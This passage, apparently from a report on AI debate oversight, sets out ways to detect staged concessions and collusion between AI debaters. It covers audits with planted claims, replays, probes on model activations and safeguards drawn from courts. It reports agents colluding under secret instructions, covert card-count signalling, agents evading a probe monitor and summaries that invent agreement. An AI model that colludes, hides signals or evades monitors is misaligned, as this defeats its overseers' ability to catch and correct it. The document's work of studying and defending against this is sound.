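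The overseer doesn't have to fix the number of planted claims in advance. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) describe how a monitor can accumulate evidence over time without raising too many false alarms, although they leave large-scale testing to later work. To apply their method to this audit, the overseer starts with a score of 1. Each concession to a planted claim multiplies the score by 0.145/0.05, or 2.9, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.855/0.95, or 0.9. The overseer raises the alarm if the score reaches 20. An honest objector has at most a 5% chance of triggering the alarm, however long the audit runs. Three concessions in a row at the start would trigger it, and with 10% staging it would take roughly 50 planted claims on average.

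Choosing which flawed claims to plant is difficult. If a flaw is too obscure for the objector to find, even an honest objector will concede. Colluding debaters may also point out a very obvious flaw to avoid being caught. The claims also have to cover subjects on which the debaters would collude. Two systems that are both trying to get a piece of software released might argue honestly about everything else, in which case planted claims about heating costs would not reveal the collusion.

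An audit measures how often an objector concedes to false claims for any reason, staged or not. A judge can use that rate as the denominator of the likelihood ratio when working out how strongly a concession supports a claim.

### Replaying the debate

A replay tests whether the argument was good enough to explain the concession. The investigator gives an independent model everything the objector had read and asks it to reply in the objector's place. If the new model refuses to concede, that is usually only weak evidence that the original concession was staged.

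In the worked example, about 25% of concessions are staged when half the claims are true. Suppose the independent model behaves like the honest opponent and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the original objector. If it refuses to concede, the chance that the original concession was staged rises only to 34%. If five such models all refuse, it rises to 66%. More refusals can't raise it above 69%, because they are evidence only that the claim is probably false, and honest objectors sometimes concede to false claims too.

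The same replay gives a judge more evidence about the claim. A judge's confidence in the claim, 82% after the original concession, should fall to 65% if the independent model refuses to concede and rise to 98% if it also concedes. Real models often share blind spots, so both changes should be smaller in practice.

The investigator can also keep the original objector and change the argument. Yuu, the scripted agent in Sasaki and Inaba's experiment, would fail this test because it would still be under instructions to agree even if the investigator replaced the advocate's last answer with an irrelevant one. The test works only if the objector still has its hidden instructions during the replay. Even then, a careful operator could make the objector seem responsive to the argument by writing a conditional instruction, such as to concede only after the advocate mentions the pump's efficiency.

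A third version of the test has a different advocate make the same points. Two debaters with an arrangement might concede to each other but not to a stranger. The investigator has to describe both advocates identically, because honest models also give more weight to a speaker whom the prompt describes as reliable.

A replay needs a control, since models sometimes change their answers without reading any argument. Batra and colleagues used a reflection condition that can serve as this control, in which a model sees only its own earlier responses. If the objector abandons its position about as often in this condition as in the replay, the advocate's argument doesn't explain the concession.

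An investigator could also use Batra and colleagues' method of forcing early answers, by making the objector answer before it reads the advocate's last argument. If the objector is already prepared to concede at that point, that argument can't be the reason. Forcing an answer after the objector reads the argument but before it explains its decision would be less informative. This would produce many false alarms, because models often decide before explaining in ordinary discussions too. Even models that kept their answers had settled on them before writing anything in 97% to 99% of cases.

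### Comparing public and private positions

An AI that concedes in public may report something different when questioned alone. To interpret a difference, an investigator has to know how honest debaters answer such questions.

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten language models hold 60 debates on six policy motions. After each of its three speeches, a debater bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory and explained the bet, out of its opponent's sight. The bets averaged 72.9 after the opening speeches, which the debaters wrote without seeing the other side's case, and 83.3 after the final speeches. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished by giving themselves at least a 75% chance of winning.

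A debater that planned to lose should expect to lose from the start, so an unusually low opening bet could be a sign of staging. But opening bets differ too much among honest models for a single threshold to work. When models debated copies of themselves, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's opening bets averaged 76.7, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's averaged 43.3 and varied widely between debates. An investigator would need a separate baseline for each model.

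A high bet followed by a concession is also hard to interpret. The objector may have given up a debate it expected to win, or it may have been overconfident when it bet and then sincerely convinced by the next argument. The models in these debates had to defend assigned sides, so their bets don't show how models normally bet before a sincere concession.

A debater can also expect to win with an argument it thinks is wrong, so its bet on winning may not match its belief about the claim. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, measured beliefs directly. They asked four models about 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, five times each, and took each model's most frequent answer as its position. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model changed its position. This left 145 questions,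 so on more than half of the original questions, at least one model's apparent belief depended on the wording.

An investigator could apply the same procedure before and after a debate. If the objector in the heat pump conversation had said before the debate that the pump was cheaper, its claim "I came in doubtful" would be untrue. If it said both before and after that the boiler was cheaper, its concession would not reflect a lasting change of mind.

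Neither result proves that anyone staged the concession. If the objector agreed with the advocate all along, someone may simply have assigned it the opposing side. If it returns to its old answer in private, it may have given in under pressure from the advocate. Models also readily argue against their own positions. When Carro and colleagues told models about a judge whose outlook conflicted with their position and let them choose which side to defend, the models tended to choose the judge's side.

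Private questioning is cheap, and Prasad and Nguyen spent only $13 running their models. But a deceptive model can lie in private too, which is the method's main weakness. Showing the bets to both debaters hardly changed them. When models debated copies of themselves, the average opening bet went from 64.1 to 63.5. But those models had no arrangement to hide, and debaters that knew an overseer was looking for low bets could report normal ones.

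### Reading internal activity

A model's internal activity may be harder to disguise than its answers. Researchers examine this activity with probes, small classifiers trained on the numbers the model computes as it processes and generates text.

Rose and colleagues trained probes on committees of four AI agents that discussed a choice and then voted. In some committees, two agents had secret instructions to steer the vote. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen colluding committee a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

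| Setting | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Committee discussions like those used in training | 1.00 |
| Other tasks, such as reviewing code or recommending shares | 0.72 to 0.93 |
| Blackjack, with one player secretly signalling the card count to another | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Agents that approved each other's work without instructions to collude | 0.49 to 0.73 |

The first three rows give the best result from five methods for each of four models. No method was best everywhere, and an overseer wouldn't know in advance which one to use, so these figures somewhat overstate what an overseer would achieve. The last row gives the range across all five methods for one model.

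The blackjack result shows why looking inside a model can be worthwhile. The colluders' signals sounded like ordinary table talk, and each pair invented its own code. Claude Sonnet 5 read the conversations after seeing examples of the committee discussions and caught 11 of the 20 colluding pairs, with no false alarms. It caught all 20 without false alarms only when its examples showed the same kind of card counting, and an overseer might not have such examples.

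A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 can still work poorly as an alarm. On the other tasks, the best method for Llama-3.1-70B caught only 38% of colluding groups at a threshold that flagged 1% of honest ones. If operators staged 10% of 1,000 debates and a probe performed equally well on them, it would flag 38 staged debates and 9 honest ones. If they staged only 1%, most of the debates it flagged would be honest (about 10, compared with about 4 staged).

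The last row of the table is the most relevant to debaters that collude without instructions. In that experiment, two agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a software fault prevented them from sending enough of it to check. At least one agent accepted the work anyway in 229 of 480 rounds. Three of the five methods did no better than chance at identifying these rounds. Rose and colleagues note that the agents may have been showing poor judgement rather than colluding deliberately, and the same uncertainty applies to a concession.

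Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that in earlier tests every colluding agent had received instructions to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the instructions. They therefore gave some agents the same instructions plus a note saying the agent had decided to refuse. A probe trained by the published method couldn't distinguish these agents from real colluders (AUROC 0.46). A probe also trained on examples of refusal separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instructions and private messages from the text the model was reading.

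The researchers also trained a probe on agents that all received the same instructions and could choose whether to follow them. This probe did respond to the agents' decisions and still scored 0.73 without the instructions. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, even its best version caught only 45% of attempts to collude.

A probe that mainly detects instructions could still expose an operator's script. But anyone who can see the prompt can read the script there, and a website operator who hides the prompt is unlikely to share the model's internal activity. The probe would be more useful if someone had also hidden the instruction from the overseer, for example by putting it in a document the objector read.

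A probe trained on staged concessions and honest refusals could score well by recognising any concession, staged or honest. Similarly, Mohsin and Rahman found that a rule that looked only for votes for the colluders' option scored 0.990 once the votes were in, but detected nothing beforehand. The probe's training examples would therefore have to include honest concessions, and the investigator should also test it on messages written before the objector gives in.

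Colluders can also try to evade a probe. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents that a monitor was reading their internal activity, the share of collusion attempts the probe caught fell from 87% to 71%. When they also told the colluders to avoid detection, it fell to 55%. Resetting the probe's threshold recovered much of the loss, but these agents had only been told to evade the probe, and agents trained to evade it might succeed more often.

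### How economists detect fixed contests

Economists have used records of results alone to look for contests that someone lost on purpose. In *Winning Isn't Everything*, Duggan and Levitt (2002) studied more than 32,000 bouts between elite Japanese sumo wrestlers from 1989 to 2000. Each wrestler fights 15 bouts in a tournament, and those who win at least eight rise in the rankings. The eighth win is worth about 11 places, while other wins are worth about three. On the last day, a win is therefore worth much more to a wrestler with seven wins than to an opponent who already has eight.

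If all the wrestlers were equally good and the bouts were independent, 19.6% would finish with seven wins and 19.6% with eight. In fact, 12.2% finished with seven and 26.0% with eight. Wrestlers who needed one more win on the last day won about 25 percentage points more often than expected. If rigging explained the whole excess, about half of these bouts were fixed. The same calculation works for an audit of concessions:

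share staged = (observed rate − honest rate) / (1 − honest rate)

For sumo, this is (0.75 − 0.50)/0.50, or 50%. For an objector that concedes to 14.5% of false claims instead of 5%, it is (0.145 − 0.05)/0.95, or 10%.

Wrestlers might also win more because they try harder when the bout matters, so Duggan and Levitt looked for patterns that effort couldn't easily explain. The next time the same two wrestlers met, the earlier winner did worse than expected, by about 7% according to Property Chronicle. By the meeting after that, results had returned to normal. This pattern suggests that wrestlers who had been handed a win threw the next bout in return. The extra wins also disappeared in three tournaments held while the media were reporting allegations of match fixing. Two former competitors had accused some wrestlers and named others as honest. The accused wrestlers were extremely successful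 in these decisive bouts, while those named as honest had no special success.

*Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions* (Porter and Zona, 1993) examined bids for state highway construction contracts. Several members of a bidding ring would bid on the same job, but only one bid seriously, while the others submitted higher, phony bids. The order of bids from companies outside the ring was related to measures of their costs, but the order of the ring's higher bids was not. The rigging could be detected because some companies didn't take part and could serve as a comparison.

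Japanese procurement auctions show another suspicious pattern, in which very few losing bids fall just above the winning one. Some losers should come close in a competitive auction, but companies that intend to lose have a reason to bid safely above the winner.

Each of these signs has at least a partial counterpart in debate.

| Sign of a fixed contest | Counterpart in debate | Main difficulty |
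|---|---|---|
| Too many wins when a win is especially valuable | More concessions when both debaters might want the same verdict | The overseer has to guess what they want |
| The loser wins the next meeting | The two sides take turns conceding to each other | Needs repeated debates between debaters that can keep track of favours |
| The excess disappears under scrutiny | Fewer concessions after the debaters learn of an audit | Honest debaters may also become more careful |
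| Phony bids unrelated to costs | Objections unrelated to a claim's real flaws | Needs claims whose flaws the overseer knows |
| Few narrow defeats | Few close verdicts | Honest concessions also produce clear verdicts |

Testing for sham objections, the counterpart of phony bids, may be the most useful approach because it doesn't depend on the concession itself. An overseer could plant both minor and serious flaws and check whether the objector attacks the serious ones. A sham objector would tend to raise points that the advocate can easily answer. An incompetent objector would do the same, so the overseer would also need results from honest debaters of similar ability. If every debater is a copy of one model, there may be no honest group to compare with.

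### False alarms from conformity

Models can concede suspiciously often simply because they conform, just as sumo wrestlers may win suspiciously often because they try harder. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiments, where no concessions were staged, models gave up a correct answer for another model's wrong one on 11.2% of general knowledge questions and 36.5% of difficult science questions. An auditor who assumed that honest models do this 5% of the time would wrongly conclude that operators had staged concessions on about 7% of the general knowledge questions and 33% of the science questions.

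Conformity can also make a sincere concession look staged on the other tests. A deferential objector concedes to weak arguments in a replay, and may return to its original answer when questioned alone. The auditor therefore has to measure how often honest objectors do these things on similar questions.

An overseer could distinguish collusion from ordinary conformity with a comparison like the one used to detect match rigging in sumo. The overseer would run two sets of debates about equally difficult false claims, giving the debaters a reason to want the same verdict in only the first set. The first set might concern the release of software, and the second an unrelated product. Ordinary conformity should produce similar concession rates in both sets, while debaters that collude to get the software released should concede more often in the first.

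Because the overseer must also measure the honest rate, telling 14.5% from 5% takes more debates, about 120 in each set, or 240 altogether. If conformity alone produces concessions in 20% of debates, staging concessions in 10% of the first set raises its rate only to 28%, and the overseer needs about 350 debates in each set. The comparison could still mislead if honest debaters are more willing to concede on one set's subject than on the other's.

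This comparison won't expose an operator's script if the script applies equally to both sets. An overseer who suspects a script can compare the objector with the same model running without the operator's instructions. Scripted concessions should disappear without the instructions, while concessions caused by conformity should remain. If the operator has trained the behaviour into the model, the overseer needs to compare it with the original model instead. Mohsin and Rahman trained a model on colluders' messages after removing the instructions to collude. In a pilot test with the same neutral instructions for all agents, those running on the trained model voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time, while those running on the original model never did.

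## Safeguards for a judge who sees one side give in

Even after tests like these, a judge may not know whether a concession was staged. Some safeguards still help because they limit how much any concession can affect the verdict. Courts have long needed such safeguards, since the parties to a lawsuit sometimes stop disagreeing before the court has ruled.

### Lawsuits with only one real side

In 1848, John Veazie sold Nathaniel Lord 250 shares in a Maine railroad company and guaranteed that its stockholders could use the Penobscot River. A month later, Lord sued him over the guarantee. The two men agreed on the facts, asked the trial court for a judgment as a formality and took the case to the US Supreme Court. Moor, a rival claimant to the river, found out and objected. In *Lord v. Veazie* (1850), the Supreme Court found that Lord and Veazie wanted the same ruling, at the expense of people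 who knew nothing about the case, and declared the judgment void.

In *United States v. Johnson* (1943), a tenant sued his landlord for charging more than the wartime rent limit. The trial court ruled for the landlord and declared the law behind the limit unconstitutional. But the tenant had sued at the landlord's request and under a false name. The landlord's lawyer had found a lawyer for the tenant. The tenant never met or paid this lawyer, and learned from a newspaper how much money he himself was claiming. The Supreme Court ordered the trial court to dismiss the suit because it was "not in any real sense adversary".

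The government, which exposed the arrangement, didn't claim that anyone had given the court false facts. The Supreme Court needed to know only who controlled the two sides. A visitor to the heat pump website could apply the same rule without knowing anything about heating. If one operator wrote the instructions for both AI systems, the visitor can treat the whole conversation as a statement by that operator, so the objector's surrender adds nothing to the advocate's case.

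Applied literally, this rule would also exclude debate as an oversight method, because the developer runs both debaters. The developer relies on opposed rewards to make them real opponents, so the rule matters in debate only when those rewards fail. The rule also works only if someone discovers the arrangement. In both lawsuits, an outsider who stood to lose from the ruling discovered it, and a website visitor rarely has such an ally.

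### Checking a prosecutor's confession of error

Prosecutors sometimes tell an appeal court that a conviction they won was a mistake, which lawyers call a confession of error. In *Young v. United States* (1942), the government had convicted a doctor for failing to keep records of mild opium preparations that he gave to his patients. It confessed error for two reasons and later withdrew one of them. The Supreme Court said that a confession deserves "great weight" but that it still had to examine the error for itself. It studied the statute and reversed the conviction for the remaining reason. It explained that its judgments bind later courts, so the parties can't settle the law by agreeing with each other.

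The Court was less strict in *Casey v. United States* (1952), where it accepted the government's confession that a search was illegal without deciding whether it was. Justice William O. Douglas objected that a court will seldom know why a party has given in. Government lawyers may be "honestly converted", he wrote, or they may be sacrificing one case to save another. He cited a citizenship case in which they had attacked a ruling in their own favour, using a legal argument that also helped them defend a treason conviction. Debaters that trade concessions across debates would be doing something similar.

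The equivalent rule for AI debate is that a judge may give weight to a concession but must still check the step that supposedly decided the argument. This takes time and works only if the judge can check that step, which GPT-4o-mini seldom could in the Disagreement Resolution experiments.

### Appointing someone to defend the abandoned side

When one side gives in, a court can also find someone else to argue against the other side. An Oklahoma jury convicted Richard Glossip of paying Justin Sneed to commit a murder, and Sneed's testimony was the only direct evidence against him. Oklahoma's attorney general later concluded that a prosecutor had knowingly let Sneed testify falsely about his psychiatric treatment. The attorney general asked the state's highest criminal court to grant Glossip a new trial, but the court refused.

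When the case reached the US Supreme Court as *Glossip v. Oklahoma* (2025), the state and Glossip agreed, so the Court appointed an outside lawyer, Christopher Michel, to defend the state court's decision. Michel argued that the prosecutor's notes were too ambiguous to show that she knew Sneed had lied. The majority examined the notes, a summary of Sneed's medical records and a psychiatrist's sworn statement, found that they supported the state's confession of error, and ordered a new trial.

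Michel's appointment left one weakness, because the two sides that agreed had also assembled the evidence. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, accused them of having "collusively excluded" material that supported an innocent reading of the notes. The majority replied that this material wasn't properly before the Court and wouldn't have changed the result. According to a footnote in Justice Amy Coney Barrett's partial dissent, Michel doubted that he had standing to object to a hearing on the evidence. A replacement debater should therefore be able to introduce new evidence and question the debater that conceded.

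The majority also cited a list of 298 earlier Oklahoma cases in which the state had confessed error. The defendant won relief in every one, although the state court was supposed to check the record each time. The list can't show whether the state's confessions were very reliable or the court didn't check them very hard.

Appointing a lawyer to defend a position that one side has abandoned doesn't seem to prevent a court from accepting a sound concession. Empirical SCOTUS's *The Invitation List* (2018), a blog post, counted 51 outside lawyers whom the Supreme Court had invited to argue since the 1960s. Those who defended the lower court's decision lost far more often than they won, and the average majority in these cases was seven of the nine justices. But an abandoned position is sometimes right. John Roberts, now the Chief Justice, won one of these cases unanimously. The figures don't show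 how often the Court would have been wrong without the extra lawyer.

### The replacement-opponent rule

When one side concedes in an AI debate, a new debater should take over that side and continue the debate. The judge still learns about the concession but also hears the best remaining objections. The overseer should tell the judge that the replacement was assigned to defend this side, so that the judge doesn't take its persistence as a sign that it believes what it argues.

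The rule also makes staging less rewarding. In the earlier payoff model, a debater with an outside interest of 3 points gained 0.4 points by conceding an open debate. If the replacement's arguments keep the chance of acceptance at 60% instead of 90%, the gain falls to 0.1. A debater with no outside interest would lose 0.2 points by conceding, down from 0.8, assuming its score still depends on the final verdict. A smaller bonus would therefore get it to admit defeat, but it might also give up open debates and leave the work to the replacement.

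An overseer could instead let the replacement concede too, and treat a second concession as confirmation. This works only if the replacement is independent. In the worked example, operators stage 10% of debates, and honest opponents concede to 60% of true claims and 5% of false ones. If the same operator also scripts the replacement in every staged debate, the likelihood ratio for two concessions is

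(0.9 × 0.60² + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1) ≈ 4.1.

That is slightly less than the ratio of 4.4 for a single concession. Two honest opponents in a row rarely both concede, so scripted pairs make up a larger share of the double concessions. If the replacement were independent and honest, the ratio would be about 53.

Independent models are hard to find even when none of them are cheating. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an evaluation by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A replacement for the debater that conceded could therefore easily miss the same flaw, even if it came from a different developer.

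Replacing a debater takes extra computation and reading time, though only in debates that end in a concession. More seriously, it also reopens disputes that the debaters had settled correctly. Letting GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking agree helped weak judges, and replacing a debater would lose some of that benefit. None of the AI debate experiments described earlier used a replacement, so the evidence for this rule comes mainly from courts.

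### Showing first answers and hiding the concession

An overseer can ask both systems for an answer before they read each other's arguments, and show those answers to the judge. If the objector on the heat pump website had privately answered that the pump was cheaper, the judge would know that "I came in doubtful" was untrue. The judge would also have two opinions formed before either system could influence the other. In one of the two adviser pairs that Jiang and colleagues tested, judges did slightly better on average with independent arguments than after a discussion that allowed switching.

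This takes only one extra question per system. However, Kim and colleagues' figure suggests that two separate answers can share a mistake, and a website operator could invent the first answers. Judges may also use several opinions badly. Tsuchiya and Baba cite research showing that people like to choose among opinions but rarely do better than they would by averaging them. In their own experiment, presenting the AI advisers as more human-like made them seem more useful in some tasks but didn't increase the pressure to conform on average. Removing the objector's name and personality would therefore probably do little to protect a visitor.

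Another option is to keep the arguments but hide whose they are. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested this on groups of five agents that all ran on the same model. After answering a question, each agent saw its own answer and that of one other agent, and then answered again. Ordinary prompts label which answer is whose, and the researchers removed those labels. When the two answers differed, they measured how often the agent adopted the other's answer (conformity) and how often it kept its own (obstinacy). In their mathematical model,

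conformity − obstinacy = [(B₂ − B₁) + (L₂ − L₁)] / T.

B₁ and B₂ are the agent's prior beliefs in its own answer and in the other agent's. L₁ and L₂ are the extra weight each answer gets from its label, and T is the total weight on all answers. Copies of one model should, on average, believe equally in both answers, so any gap comes from the labels. For Qwen2.5-32B on general knowledge questions, the gap was 0.608 with labels and 0.024 without them.

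The models in these tests deferred to the other agent far more often than they were stubborn. Batra and colleagues, however, found that models gave more weight to text labelled as their own, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on the model or the prompt. Removing the labels should reduce both biases, but it doesn't ensure good decisions. An agent that chose between the two answers by tossing a coin would also have a gap of zero, but its concessions would be worthless as evidence.

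Choi and colleagues studied debaters, but an overseer could apply the idea to a judge by listing the arguments for each answer without naming the speakers. Hiding only who conceded probably wouldn't be enough, since GPT-4o-mini accepted nearly every consensus in Disagreement Resolution even though it had no record of which adviser had switched. The overseer would have to hide the agreement itself, which would also hide the information in an honest concession.

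### Requiring evidence, adding friction and warning the audience

After their experiment with agents that changed sides, Lee and Lee proposed several protections for users. One would require an agent to have outside evidence before changing its position, so that disagreement from other agents wouldn't be enough. Under this rule, the objector in the heat pump conversation couldn't concede until someone produced the local prices of gas and electricity, which would also let visitors work out the answer for themselves.

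A strict version of the rule would block some honest concessions, because a debater can discover an error in reasoning without any new facts. In the number puzzle, noticing that GPT-4o's method used only three of the four numbers was enough to reveal the error. A better rule would accept a concession based on either new evidence or a specific step that the judge can check. The debater's account of why it changed its mind shouldn't count as either, since models often settle on an answer before they write their reasons.

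Lee and Lee also suggest showing users whether the agents share tools, memory or sources, and marking places where several agents repeat the same evidence. If the agents converge quickly, the interface could ask the user to pause and reflect, request a justification, or delay revealing that the agents agree. They haven't tested these ideas. They acknowledge that slowing users down in these ways adds to their workload, and suggest doing it more when the stakes are high.

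Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment gives some indication of how well friction works. Besides making a first prediction, participants had to select the features that each AI's explanation mentioned, to show they had read it. They still relied too much on advisers that strongly agreed. But every version of the experiment included these steps, so overreliance might have been worse without them. Friction can also have side effects, as the rating questions did in the homeopathy experiments.

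A simpler measure is to tell the audience that one operator runs both agents. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes people more careful when one agent concedes to the other. The nearest evidence is in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), which found that people resisted adopting expressions they thought an AI had written. In groups with a high proportion of agents, people were most willing to adopt the agents' expressions but least satisfied with the resulting consensus. Resistance also weakened with continued exposure to the agents, so a warning at the start of a long conversation might lose its effect.

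A notice that one operator controls both agents would appear on honest and scripted conversations alike, so it couldn't help visitors tell them apart. Covert operators wouldn't display it, and visitors might take its absence as a sign that the agents were independent.

### Summaries that invent agreement

A judge who reads only a summary of a debate faces another risk, because the summary may report an agreement that the debaters never reached. Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, built a system to catch this. It works in three steps:

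1. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, summarises the debate. Its prompt pushes it towards a consensus and gives it no option to report that there isn't one.
2. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checks whether each sentence follows from the debate records and the documents the debaters used. At least 95% of the sentences must pass.
3. If the summary fails, the first model gets a limited number of attempts to correct it. If these fail too, the system publishes a report of the unresolved disagreements instead.

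In a test on 90 simulated debates in a crisis committee with a fixed budget, the checker found support for only 29% of sentences in the first drafts when conflict was severe and 18% when it was mild. Corrections raised these figures to 62% and 59%. The system still withheld 75% of the summaries in severe conflicts and 60% in mild ones, which is a serious drawback for anyone who needs a recommendation.

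The choice of checker made a large difference. When Gemini 3 Flash checked its own summaries, it approved unsupported compromises 85.6% of the time. The scores come from an AI checker, and Masłowski and Chudziak say researchers still need to compare its judgments with people's.

In a small user study, 33 people, mostly students or graduates in technical subjects, read the debate logs and compared ordinary summaries with the system's reports. When the debaters were deadlocked, participants rated their trust in the system's report of disagreement at 3.27 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.45 for the ordinary summary's invented compromise. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.4 points for the difference. In a second scenario, about allocating energy, trust in the two versions was similar. Two thirds of participants found the ordinary summaries more fluent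 and diplomatic, but 75.8% recognised the system's report on the deadlock as more faithful to the evidence.

These participants could compare the summaries with the original debate, which a busy judge might not do. The study measured trust, not whether people made better decisions. Masłowski and Chudziak's system also wouldn't stop a staged concession, because it checks a summary only against the debate. If the objector wrote "you've convinced me", a summary that reports its agreement is accurate.

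### The cost of ignoring concessions

A judge who ignored all concessions would not be misled by staged ones, but would lose the information in honest ones. Suppose half of all claims are true and honest objectors behave as in the worked example. A judge with no other information accepts a claim if the objector concedes and rejects it otherwise. The table shows how often this judge would be right.

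| Share of all debates staged | Staged whether the claim is true or false | Staged only for false claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| 10% | 74.8% | 68.0% |
| 25% | 70.6% | 53.8% |
| 50% | 63.8% | 30.0% |

A judge who ignored concessions and guessed would be right 50% of the time. If operators stage concessions without regard to the truth, following concessions is better than guessing even when half of the debates are staged. If they stage them only for false claims, guessing becomes better once they stage about 29% of all debates. Real judges can also weigh the arguments, so they lose less by ignoring a concession than this judge does.

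It makes sense to discount concessions heavily where operators have a motive to promote false claims, as on a sales website, and less where staging is rare. In both cases, a concession can affect a judge's confidence without settling the verdict, much as a confession of error does in court.

If concessions count for little or the rules forbid them, debaters have to keep defending answers they no longer believe. They produce misleading arguments that the judge must sort through, and training that rewards winning could make them better at misleading the judge. Bringing in a replacement spares the original debater, but the replacement may also have to defend an answer it doesn't believe.

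Allowing partial concessions would reduce the problem. In *Lord v. Veazie*, the Supreme Court approved of opponents who admit facts they know to be true, as long as they still have a real dispute. A debater could likewise accept individual points without giving up its side. The heat pump objector could agree that the pump delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity, but still insist on seeing the prices.
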